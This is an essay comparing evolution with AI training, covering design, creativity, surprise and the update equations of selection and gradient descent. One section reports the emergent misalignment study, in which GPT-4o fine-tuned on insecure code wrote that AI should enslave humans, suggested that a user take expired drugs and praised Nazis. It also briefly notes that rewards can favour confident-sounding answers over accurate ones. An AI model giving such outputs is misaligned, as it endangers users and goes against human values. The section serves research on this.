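Reiss is right that nothing in nature corresponds to a breeder's picture of the perfect dog. But the conditions for existence don't explain everything biologists want to know. Slow wolves meet their conditions for existence, since they exist, yet swift wolves can still replace them. Reiss used "narrow-sense selection" for differences in survival and reproduction caused by organisms' distinguishing features, and he accepted that it is essential for explaining some changes. This is close to Sober's selection for a trait. Dennett's account needs only this kind of selection, because useful changes to an eye can accumulate without a best possible eye as the goal.

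### Creativity and credit

Most philosophers of creativity would object to calling evolution creative, even if we give up the word "design". On the standard account, a creative product has to be original, valuable and the result of an intentional process. Currie and Turner illustrate this with Velcro. In 1941 the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral noticed how burrs clung to his trousers and his dog. After about eight years he had two strips of material, one covered in tiny hooks and the other in tiny loops. Velcro was original and useful, and he had developed it intentionally.

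The philosopher Berys Gaut calls the required way of working "flair". A person who acts with flair has a purpose and understands the materials. She uses judgment instead of following rules mechanically, and she can tell when to continue, change course or stop. Gaut requires flair because he thinks creativity deserves praise. Oysters make pearls and movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are new and valuable, but nobody calls an oyster creative. Gaut says this is because an oyster isn't an agent.

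Currie and Turner set out the resulting case against evolution in five steps:

1. What a creative process produces has a special value.
2. A process can be creative only if it is intentional.
3. Evolution isn't intentional.
4. So evolution isn't creative.
5. So the products of evolution may be valuable, but they lack the value that comes from creativity.

Currie and Turner reject the second step, and their first argument borrows a distinction from Gaut himself. Gaut holds that people often use imagination to be creative, but that imagination isn't what makes an act creative. Currie and Turner say the same about purpose and understanding. Humans use them to be creative, but other processes may be creative without them.

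They then describe a kind of flair that evolution could have. A process has it if it combines, explores or transforms possibilities (the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity), responds to its circumstances, is spontaneous, and prompts people to ask how it produced its results. Their main example is the ceratopsids, horned dinosaurs such as *Triceratops*, which evolved a great variety of headgear from a basic plan of nasal horn and bony frill. The results depended on the animals' surroundings and ancestry, they would have been hard to predict from the ancestral form, and palaeontologists have worked hard to explain them.

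A person who knocks over a pot of paint and leaves a beautiful pattern deserves no credit for it, and most people would hesitate to call the accident creative. Gaut can say that this is because nobody intended the pattern. But where the paint lands also doesn't depend on whether the result is any good, whereas an artist keeps what works and builds on it. Natural selection also keeps what works and builds on it. The example therefore doesn't show that creativity requires someone to praise, and so far Currie and Turner are right that an account of creativity loses little by dropping praise.

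We lose more if we drop the requirement of understanding. De Mestral found that cotton wore out quickly, so he switched to nylon. He could tell from the defect what kind of change to look for, whereas mutations arise without regard to need. Evolution can match an inventor's results, but it can't diagnose a fault, and that ability is much of what people admire in inventors. Currie and Turner mildly prefer a single concept of creativity but would accept two, one with intention and one without. Two concepts seem better, because the two processes differ in how they find solutions, not only in who gets credit.

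Their proposed conditions also have the weakness of making creativity depend partly on observers. They explain spontaneity partly by unpredictability, and a process can prompt inquiry only if there are people to inquire. If palaeontologists learned to predict the shapes of dinosaurs' horns and lost interest in them, evolution would count as less creative, even though nothing about the dinosaurs had changed.

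Currie and Turner's second argument relies even more on observers. It holds that a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic engagement and if learning how they came about deepens that engagement. Ceratopsid skulls easily meet this standard. Museum staff consider how the skulls look when preparing and displaying them, and visitors can enjoy them as variations on a theme. But gemstones, meteorites and the landscape inside an old volcanic crater also meet the standard. Currie and Turner reply that people don't treat everything this way (few visit mud puddles, for example), and that it may be correct to call geological processes creative.

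Currie and Turner accept that the account also makes the accidental paint spill creative, and say that people resist this only because they confuse creativity with praise. Yet their earlier comparison of evolution with spilled paint relied on the fact that selection responds to the environment, so the two accounts conflict over the spill. They acknowledge some tension and suggest that the relevant engagement may be the kind that makes people wonder about the process and find something like flair in it. That repair is sensible, but it makes creativity depend mostly on the process again. A product's beauty is a reason to look for creativity, but whether the product is the result of creativity depends on how it came about.

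### Which parts of an AI model have a designer

AI developers have aims, so none of these objections applies to them. How much of a finished model they designed is a separate question. In Paley's strict sense, a person designs something by working out an arrangement so that it will perform a function. Developers do this with a model's architecture, the pattern in which its calculations connect. They also design the training program, the loss and the rules for scoring answers, and they choose the training text.

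The developers of a language model don't work out the values of its parameters or the mechanisms those values produce. If the model learns to add two numbers, its developers may have wanted that result, but they specified none of the steps it uses to reach a sum. A researcher who later works out those steps is in much the same position as a biologist who works out what a white coat does for a polar bear.

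Many of a model's habits fall between these two cases. Suppose developers reward polite answers and the model becomes polite. They intended the politeness and can fairly take credit for it, but they did not design whatever produces it inside the model. A patron who commissions a portrait similarly chooses the subject and leaves the brushwork to the painter. But the painter plans the brushwork, whereas nobody plans the mechanism that training produces. Abilities that the developers neither wanted nor foresaw are even further from design in the strict sense, though training may have designed them in Dennett's wider sense.

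People who work on AI often sum this up by saying that models are grown, not crafted. The comparison fits the learned mechanisms, which nobody crafts, just as a gardener chooses the seed, soil and water but doesn't put a tomato plant's cells in place. It fits the rest of the process less well, because developers craft the training procedure deliberately and with great skill. A tomato seed carries evolved instructions, so the gardener knows roughly what will come up, whereas a network starts with largely random parameters and what it becomes depends on data and a loss that people selected. Developers can also change the loss partway through training, go back to an earlier copy of the model, or start again with a different architecture.

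Fodor's grandmother and Sober's toy show why having aims doesn't give developers control over these mechanisms. The grandmother's intention determines what she is trying to get, but not which other features come with the plants she picks, so she ends up with elaborate roots she never asked for. Similarly, developers' intentions determine what they want from a model, but training favours whatever improves the score. Fodor noted that what a process selects for is much like what a reward reinforces. If accurate answers and confident-sounding answers always earned the same score, a developer who cared only about accuracy could still end up with a model that had learned to sound confident.

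Currie and Turner name sophisticated AI as an obvious place to look for creativity without an agent. Training has several of the features they list, since it responds to its data and produces results that researchers struggle to predict and then try to explain. Developers can also have flair in Gaut's sense, because they have a purpose, understand their tools, and can judge when to stop a run. They deserve credit for a good architecture, as de Mestral did for Velcro. For an ability they didn't plan, they deserve credit mainly for noticing it and for what they did with it next. Blame is less limited, because a developer who chooses to release a model knowing that nobody has worked out its mechanisms is answerable for that choice, even if nobody designed the part that goes wrong.

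## Who can be surprised by what

A process can surprise a mind, as when biologists misjudge what evolution can produce or AI developers misjudge what training will produce. Some people also claim that minds have surprised the process that made them, for example by saying that evolution never saw science coming.

The chemist Leslie Orgel gave biologists a rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." It means they shouldn't conclude that a trait couldn't have evolved just because they can't think how. Taken literally, the rule is agential thinking, since evolution isn't clever. But selection tests variants in vast numbers of organisms over millions of years, and finds many solutions that a biologist will miss. Orgel's rule is about biologists being surprised, and it gives no reason to think that evolution could be.

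### Davidson on surprise

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. To be surprised, he argued, he must notice that what he believes now differs from what he believed before. This requires believing that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson concluded that only a creature with the concept of belief can be surprised, and he thought having this concept required language.

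The conclusion is controversial, because a dog that runs to greet its owner and finds a stranger certainly seems surprised. We could weaken Davidson's account to require only an expectation and some response to its failure. Evolution doesn't meet even this requirement. Failing to foresee a discovery is different from expecting it not to happen, and no part of natural selection represented a future in which organisms would never discover it. Darwin's discovery therefore didn't contradict any expectation.

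Developers easily meet Davidson's stricter requirement, but it is often hard to tell afterwards what they believed. A developer may never have asked herself whether a model trained on one task would change its behaviour on another, and once she knows the answer she may feel that she expected it all along. A prediction she wrote down beforehand is much better evidence of what she believed.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

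The best case for saying that evolution can literally be surprised comes from mathematics. Let p be the share of a population that belongs to some type, w the fitness of that type, and w̄ the average fitness of the population. After one round of selection, the type's new share is

p' = p·w/w̄.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, has the same form. To get the new probability of a hypothesis, you multiply its old probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. A type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and the average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence.

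The surprisal of a piece of evidence is minus the logarithm of its probability, so improbable evidence has a high surprisal. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

Suppose 90 per cent of wolves are slow and 10 per cent are swift. Half the slow wolves and all the swift ones survive a hard winter, so their fitnesses are 0.5 and 1. The average fitness is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The swift wolves' share rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 1/0.55, or about 0.18, and the surprisal is −log₂ 0.55, or about 0.86 bits. If every wolf had survived, the average fitness would have been 1 and the surprisal zero. On this reading, a population is more surprised the worse its make-up suits the conditions it meets.

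But the same formula applies to things that have no expectations, such as gravel. Suppose that 90 per cent of the grains in a river bed are fine and 10 per cent are coarse, and a flood washes away half the fine grains and none of the coarse ones. The coarse grains' share rises to 18 per cent, and the surprisal is again 0.86 bits. Slow wolves are common because they did well in earlier winters, so the population carries information about the past, but so does the gravel, which earlier floods shaped. Inheritance lets wolves accumulate a much richer record, but the record becomes an expectation only if something uses it to predict the next winter. A biologist could do that, but selection only changes the shares after the winter has come.

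The surprisal also depends on how we measure fitness. Suppose we count offspring instead of survivors, and every surviving wolf leaves two cubs. The fitnesses are now 1 and 2, and the average is 1.1. The swift type's new share is still 0.18, because doubling every fitness doesn't change the ratio. But the supposed surprisal is now −log₂ 1.1, or about −0.14 bits, which is impossible because a probability can't be greater than 1. The Bayesian reading of w̄ therefore works only when fitness is a probability, such as the chance of surviving a winter. Even then, 0.86 bits is the surprisal of one randomly chosen wolf's survival, for an observer who knows the survival rates but not whether the wolf is swift.

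A related measure doesn't depend on the scale. It is the sum, over all types, of each type's new share times the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old share. For the wolves this is about 0.04 bits, whether we count survivors or cubs. It measures how far selection moved the population, but a population can move a long way without anyone having expected it to stay where it was.

Even if the surprisal counted as real surprise, it would mostly be surprise about the environment, because in the comparison with Bayes' rule the types are the hypotheses and the winter is the evidence. A new type produced by mutation starts with a share of zero, which the formula can never raise, so biologists have to add mutation to the model separately. If we still read the share as a probability, every mutation would be infinitely surprising, even one that makes no difference to the organism.

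Evolved organisms are also part of one another's environments, so a product of evolution can cause a high surprisal in this sense. If people invent an antibiotic that kills all but one in a thousand bacteria in a population, the surprisal for that population is about 10 bits. This is the closest the Bayesian reading comes to minds surprising evolution. But a natural poison that killed as many bacteria would give the same surprisal, so the number doesn't depend on whether a mind was involved.

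Surprisal applies literally in the pretraining of language models, where the usual loss is the surprisal of the next piece of text. But it is the model that assigns these probabilities, and it assigns them to text. Gradient descent assigns no probabilities to the kinds of model it might produce, so the loss doesn't measure how surprising the resulting model is to the training process.

### Yudkowsky's imagined observers

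Humans can't surprise evolution, so a writer who wants to show how surprising they were needs an observer they can surprise. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) uses two, who have seen the whole history of the universe but have never come across an intelligence, even their own. Believer thinks that early humans, with their brains and language, may soon design complicated things much faster than natural selection can. Skeptic takes this to mean about 50 per cent faster, but Believer means a thousand times faster.

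Skeptic's doubts are reasonable given what he has seen. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without building complex machinery, and a hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell. He can't see how brains could build such machinery without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Believer answers that the first molecule to copy itself was also unlike anything before it. Yet even Believer is far too cautious. His boldest prediction is that after another billion years of evolution, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

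By writing "somehow", Yudkowsky acknowledges a difficulty in his set-up. Anyone who can expect things and argue about them already has a mind, so he has to stipulate that his observers have overlooked their own minds.

One reader asked whether the dialogue was only a surface analogy, and the reply was that it was: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another objected that it shows radical change to be possible but not probable. This is correct, because Yudkowsky knew the outcome when he wrote it. Someone could write a similar dialogue about a predicted revolution that never came, and Skeptic would be right. The dialogue is better evidence about hindsight, since it shows how easily sensible observers could have failed to expect something that now seems obvious.

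### Machines that only follow orders

Ada Lovelace made an argument in 1843 that implies machines can't surprise the people who program them. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise, mainly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He might assume in a hurry that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget that he had only assumed it, and find out later that he was wrong. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly suppose that someone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

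Lovelace and Turing can both be right, because her claim is about what a machine does and his is about what people manage to work out. A computer that trains a network executes its instructions exactly, but the developers who gave them don't know what values the parameters will end up with. Turing could have avoided his surprise by checking the circuit, whereas often nobody can find out what a large network will do without running it.

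Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made this kind of surprise part of a test. They worked on artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulations and robots that behave like living things, and they thought that their colleagues called too many results "emergent". Their test has three clauses:

1. Design: a designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
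2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a second language.
3. Surprise: the two languages are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One system that passes the test is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. When the ant lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. When it lands on a white square, it paints it black and turns right. After a great many moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction, which isn't obvious even to someone who knows the rules. A wall-following robot fails if its designers gave it one rule for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, because anyone who knows both rules can easily deduce what it will do.

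The same system can stop counting as emergent once observers get used to it. Three simple steering rules make simulated birds fly in a flock, which Ronald and colleagues say was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987. By the time they wrote, film-makers and others had used the method so widely in computer graphics that it arguably no longer surprised anyone. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from what an observer expected should write down their expectations before the experiment.

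The test doesn't apply to natural evolution. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) restricts it to systems "engineered by man, not those that occur naturally", which is why its first clause requires a designer. A real flock of birds can't pass, even if it surprises a naturalist. Robots can pass even if their behaviour evolved in a computer, because people specified the sensors, the movements and the measure of success. Researchers who evolve digital organisms have had many surprises of this kind. The restriction is a choice about the test's scope and doesn't show that nature contains no emergence.

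Ronald and Sipper also distinguish three grades of surprise in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*. An engineer who assembles a motel from standard rooms wants "unsurprise", and well-understood theories let her get it. An engineer who uses a neural network has to accept "unsurprising surprise", which stays within bounds she anticipated. "Surprising surprise" leaves the observer completely taken aback, and Ronald and Sipper expect people to feel it if anyone ever creates a new form of life.

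Ronald and Sipper's example of the middle grade is a scanner that uses a neural network to recognise faces. It is right 98.5 per cent of the time in the laboratory, but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting there is different, but she still can't explain the failure in terms of the network's parameters, so she can only retrain it there. They add that such a network surprises its designer whenever she thinks hard about it, even when it works as intended.

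By Davidson's standard, this last feeling isn't surprise, because the engineer expected the scanner to work in the laboratory and it did. She may be amazed that it worked because she can't explain why, but only the result at the city hall proved one of her beliefs false. Being unable to explain something is different from being unable to predict it. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, and a developer may likewise know from experience how well a network will perform without knowing how it works.

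### Emergent misalignment

In one recent case, a result of training surprised AI researchers, and there is a record of what other researchers had expected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code, and the reply contains code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

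Betley and colleagues expected the model to learn the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it did so in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It wrote in some that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they clashed with human values, compared with none from the original model. In later tests with GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

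The 20 per cent figure comes from questions that tended to bring out bad answers. On a separate set that the team had registered in advance, the figure for GPT-4o was 6 per cent, according to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) with Owain Evans, who supervised the work. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The team excluded incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. Even 6 per cent is a large change from a model that gave practically no such answers in thousands of attempts.

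Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to find the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become similarly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So training on insecure code is not enough by itself to produce the effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, since giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious. They also found the effect after training a model on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

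The team discovered this by accident. Evans told AXRP that they had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave themselves low scores for alignment, so Jan Betley asked them open-ended questions, such as whom they would invite to dinner. Some answers listed leading Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first because he thought fine-tuning might have broken the model and made its answers random.

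The fine-tuning program could not detect that any of this was unusual, because it calculated the loss only on the coding examples, and by that measure training was going well. The answers about dinner guests surprised the people who had asked the question.

After the announcement, some people said the result was obvious. Evans replied, in an exchange quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that the team had surveyed researchers before publishing. Those researchers didn't know the results and didn't expect them. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts. Evans called it "a little survey" on the 80,000 Hours podcast and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

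A small survey can't show that nobody would have predicted the result, but it is much better evidence than people's memories of what they used to think. It also avoids the problem of the developer who never considered the question, because respondents had to consider it. Anyone who judged the result unlikely had an expectation that the result could contradict.

Experts who knew the result still disagreed about how surprising it was. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the spread from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another argues that it isn't, because a 2024 study had already found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might undo refusal on every topic. This explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well, since Betley and colleagues found that the models trained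 on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. A model trained to stop refusing didn't show the same broad misalignment.

People can also disagree because they made different kinds of predictions. Someone who has long believed that training generalises in strange ways can fairly say she expected this sort of result. But the particular result could still surprise her unless she also predicted that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis. In Ronald and Sipper's terms, it would be an unsurprising surprise for her and a surprising surprise for a researcher who had expected the model to learn only the coding task.

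The second referee also objected to the word "emergent". According to the paper's supplement, Betley and colleagues use it for behaviour that appears as models get larger and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from weaker models. Under the test for artificial life, however, behaviour is emergent only if an observer who knows the design cannot see how it leads to the behaviour. By that test, emergent misalignment could stop being emergent once researchers understand it, as simulated flocking did.

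That may already be starting to happen. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict before fine-tuning which questions would draw the worst answers afterwards. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the training examples, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test questions was from that average. The closer a question was to the average, the more evil the answers tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For models without the fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07.

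The correlation probably makes the method look more accurate than it is for single questions. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. The method also predicts which questions will bring out more evil, which a researcher could know without having foreseen that insecure code would bring out any. But the correlation shows that the original model contains information about how the effect will spread, so a researcher who measures that information has less reason to be surprised than the people Evans surveyed.

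Other work suggests that the effect is less regular than the first results implied. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples in a different format without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, the effect fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce the effect in 12 openly available models and found it consistently across random seeds in only two. A researcher who read the first results and now expects any narrow training on bad examples to make a model broadly malicious could be surprised again when a model changes little.

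## How selection and gradient descent compare as searches

AI developers can learn about training from naturalists' experience of evolution only to the extent that selection and gradient descent work in similar ways. A single step of each follows almost the same equation, at least under simplifying assumptions. But they differ in how much each step can achieve, what they act on, and where their standards of success come from.

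### The two update equations

Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived an equation for how selection changes the average value of a trait, such as the running speed of wolves:

change in mean trait = G × slope of ln W̄.

W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and the slope is how fast the logarithm of W̄ rises as the mean trait rises. G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation among individuals that offspring inherit. If G is 0.5 and the slope is 0.2, the mean speed rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in one generation.

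The equation for gradient descent is

change in parameter = −learning rate × slope of loss.

The learning rate is the step size, which developers choose. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 2, the parameter changes by −0.2. The change has the opposite sign to the slope because training lowers a loss, whereas selection in Lande's equation raises mean fitness. We can remove this difference by treating fitness with its sign reversed as a loss, as *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) does. The wolves' slope is then −0.2, and a learning rate of 0.5 gives the same change of 0.1. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent".

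The wolves follow a slope that nobody calculates, because the deaths of slow wolves have the effect that a calculation has in training. Lande started from a breeders' rule that offspring keep a fixed fraction of their parents' advantage over the population. He then showed that this advantage equals the trait's total variance times the slope of log mean fitness, if the trait follows a bell curve. Suppose the total variance is 1 and half of it is heritable. If the slope is 0.2, the wolves that breed are on average 0.2 faster than the whole population, and their cubs keep half of that, or 0.1.

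Lande assumed that each animal's fitness doesn't depend on what the others are like, that the population is infinitely large, and that the variance stays constant while the mean changes. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the breeders' rule also relies strongly on parental genotypes following a bell curve, which nobody can observe. Once selection has used up the genetic variation, as in Castle's rats, G is zero and even a steep slope produces no change. Gradient descent doesn't need variation, because it can adjust a single model.

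Many search methods fit a still more general formula. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits any change into a push towards better performance, a factor that rescales the push, a bias and random noise. In evolution, the rescaling factor is the pattern of variation in the population. If swift wolves also tend to have thin fur, selection for speed will thin the fur too. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. The equation he derives it from would hold even for the gravel in a flooded river bed, so fitting the formula is weak evidence that two processes behave alike.

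The formula makes it easy to see that the two searches can differ in momentum. Many developers use Adam, a version of gradient descent in which each step also depends on recent gradients. This momentum can carry a model past a low point in the loss. In Lande's model, a population with constant fitnesses has no inertia and doesn't overshoot a peak. Grimmer shows that adding the right amount of random noise turns ordinary gradient descent into a faithful simulation of an evolving asexual population, but that Adam's momentum must be changed before the same is true of Adam.

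### Training networks by mutation

A program can also follow a gradient without calculating it. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a procedure that mutates a neural network by adding a small random number to each parameter. The program keeps any mutation that lowers the loss but may undo one that raises it, and is more likely to do so the larger the rise. Mutations are about as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, but the program undoes more of those that raise it, so the average step lowers the loss.

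Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations become very small, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. They tested it on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs varied, but the average of many runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The equivalence doesn't hold when mutations are large, and it doesn't cover populations of networks that influence one another or mutations that change how a network is wired.

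Grimmer objects that the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics, not population genetics, and calls the result "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist". That is a good reason not to use it to model the evolution of wolves. But the result does show that a search can be blind in both senses that apply to evolution and still move, on average, in the direction gradient descent would calculate.

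Researchers have recently trained large language models with a related method called an evolution strategy. A program makes several copies of a model and adds different random noise to each copy's parameters. It scores the copies on a task, then shifts the original model's parameters towards the noise added to high-scoring copies and away from the noise added to low-scoring ones. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters this way, using only 30 copies per step.

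The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A model with three billion parameters solved 10 per cent of the problems before fine-tuning, 32.5 per cent after the most successful form of reinforcement learning tested, and 60.5 per cent after the evolution strategy.

The size of that advantage is disputed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used two of the smaller models that Qiu and colleagues had used to compare evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that relies on gradients. The two methods finished within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other. Even a tie is impressive for a method that never calculates a gradient, because many researchers had expected it not to work with billions of parameters.

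Two training methods can reach similar scores by changing a model in very different ways. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with four billion parameters on Countdown and three other tasks. On Countdown alone, accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to 75.1 per cent after 100 steps of an evolution strategy, and to 74.5 per cent with GRPO. But the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost unrelated direction.

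Hoy and colleagues explain most of this movement as a random walk. If most directions of change don't affect the score, noise accumulates in those directions and covers a squared distance of α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With their settings, this is 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100/30, or 7,500, which gives a distance of about 86.6. They measured 87.3, so a search that learned nothing would have moved the parameters almost as far.

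The extra movement had side effects. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy, but had risen to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. Similarly, variants that make no difference to fitness can become common in a population by chance. This process, called genetic drift, is also weaker in larger populations. So even if two searches follow the same slope and reach the same score, a developer can't assume that they have had the same effect on the parts of the model that weren't scored, where surprises such as emergent misalignment appear.

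Fine-tuning starts with a model that already works. Pretraining from random parameters by mutation is harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found that it needed very large populations, and they tried up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Their model reached a slightly lower loss than one trained with gradients, but the two networks had different designs, so the result doesn't show which search is better. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that an evolution strategy's average step approaches the gradient in models with many parameters if the noise is small enough. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) has since tested refinements of their method on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

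Evolution strategies differ from natural selection in two ways. People choose the score, and after each step the program combines the results from all the copies into one model, so no copy leaves descendants of its own.

### Information and the genome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the two searches in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the most important known difference is how much information each can store. They estimate that natural selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation.

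Yudkowsky's 2008 measure of optimisation helps to explain why the number is so small. Under this measure, rejecting half of the candidates equals 1 bit. If half of all wolf cubs die before breeding, selection among them supplies at most about 1 bit, and less if some of the deaths are bad luck. It could supply 8 bits only if just one cub in 256 survived to breed. Luck also strongly affects whether new variants survive. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) gives an example from a standard model in which a variant with a 1 per cent advantage has a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

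This way of counting suits asexual lineages best. When organisms have two parents, selection can act on many genes at once, and offspring can combine the successful ones. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* cites a result by MacKay that recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, lets a population gain information from selection faster. So "a handful of bits" is a rough figure that varies with how organisms reproduce.

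Gradient descent gets a separate slope for every parameter from each batch of text, whereas a mutation test gives only one score for all the changes together. In a model with four billion parameters, a random step typically has about 1/63,000 of its length in the direction of the gradient (one over the square root of the number of parameters). The slopes all come from the same batch, so they aren't billions of independent facts. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares plausibly claim that a model can learn more from a thousand batches than selection encodes in a thousand generations. Fine-tuning worked with 30 copies, while pretraining needed far more, which suggests that the gradient's advantage depends on how much the model still has to learn.

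The human genome limits what selection can store. It has about three billion DNA letters, each one of four and so carrying 2 bits, which makes about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection can only favour genes that influence how the brain grows and learns, so it can't set the connections in an adult brain one by one. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of the finished model directly. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

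Yudkowsky and Soares think this bottleneck pushed selection towards compact solutions. Genes that make people real friends may be simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to when faking friendship is useful. A model has room for many separate patterns of conversation, so training is under less pressure to find one compact solution. The difference in storage is clear, but its effect on friendship is a conjecture, and biologists don't have a complete account of how friendship evolved.

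Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters within a fixed architecture. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it performs only about 500 steps in sequence for each piece of text. Yudkowsky and Soares made a "wild guess" that language models in 2024 were mostly huge collections of shallow patterns. They added that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow, and that a model can go through more steps by writing out its reasoning. Developers can change the limit by building or using models differently.

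### Populations, rivals and human-made data

An ordinary training run changes one model, whereas a population contains many variants at once. Suppose one wolf carries a gene for speed and another a gene for better hearing. Because wolves reproduce sexually, descendants of the two can inherit both genes. In an asexual species, the two lineages would compete until the second improvement happened to arise in a lineage that already had the first.

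Otwinowski and colleagues explain why recombination can be better than mutation at producing useful variants. When most changes are harmful and only a few directions are safe, a population is like a walker on a narrow ridge, and random mutations mostly lead off it. The variants already in the population have survived selection, so under suitable conditions mixing them produces offspring spread along the ridge.

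Recombination can also break up combinations of genes that work well only together. Grimmer describes an answer from the biologist Sewall Wright, who had worked on cattle breeding and thought the best results came from many small herds that occasionally exchanged their best bulls. A small group can drift by chance through a region of low fitness and reach a higher peak on the other side, and its isolation protects its combination of genes. Critics replied that few natural populations have this structure, and that breeding with the next group would break up the migrants' gene combinations.

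If groups stop interbreeding, they become separate species and can keep different solutions indefinitely. A training run normally ends with one model, though developers can choose to train several and compare or merge them. Grimmer's equivalence between gradient descent and evolution holds only for asexual populations, so it leaves out recombination and the barriers between species, both of which shaped humans.

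Fitness also changes as organisms change. Suppose animals fight for mates, and being one unit larger than its rivals raises an animal's log fitness by 0.2. If all its rivals become one unit larger, its log fitness falls by 0.3. Selection depends on the differences between individuals, so with a genetic variance (G) of 0.5, the average size still rises by 0.1 units. But if every animal is one unit larger, each gains 0.2 from its own size and loses 0.3 from its rivals' size, so log mean fitness falls by 0.1. Lande thought that this kind of harmful evolution must be fairly common and might contribute to some extinctions.

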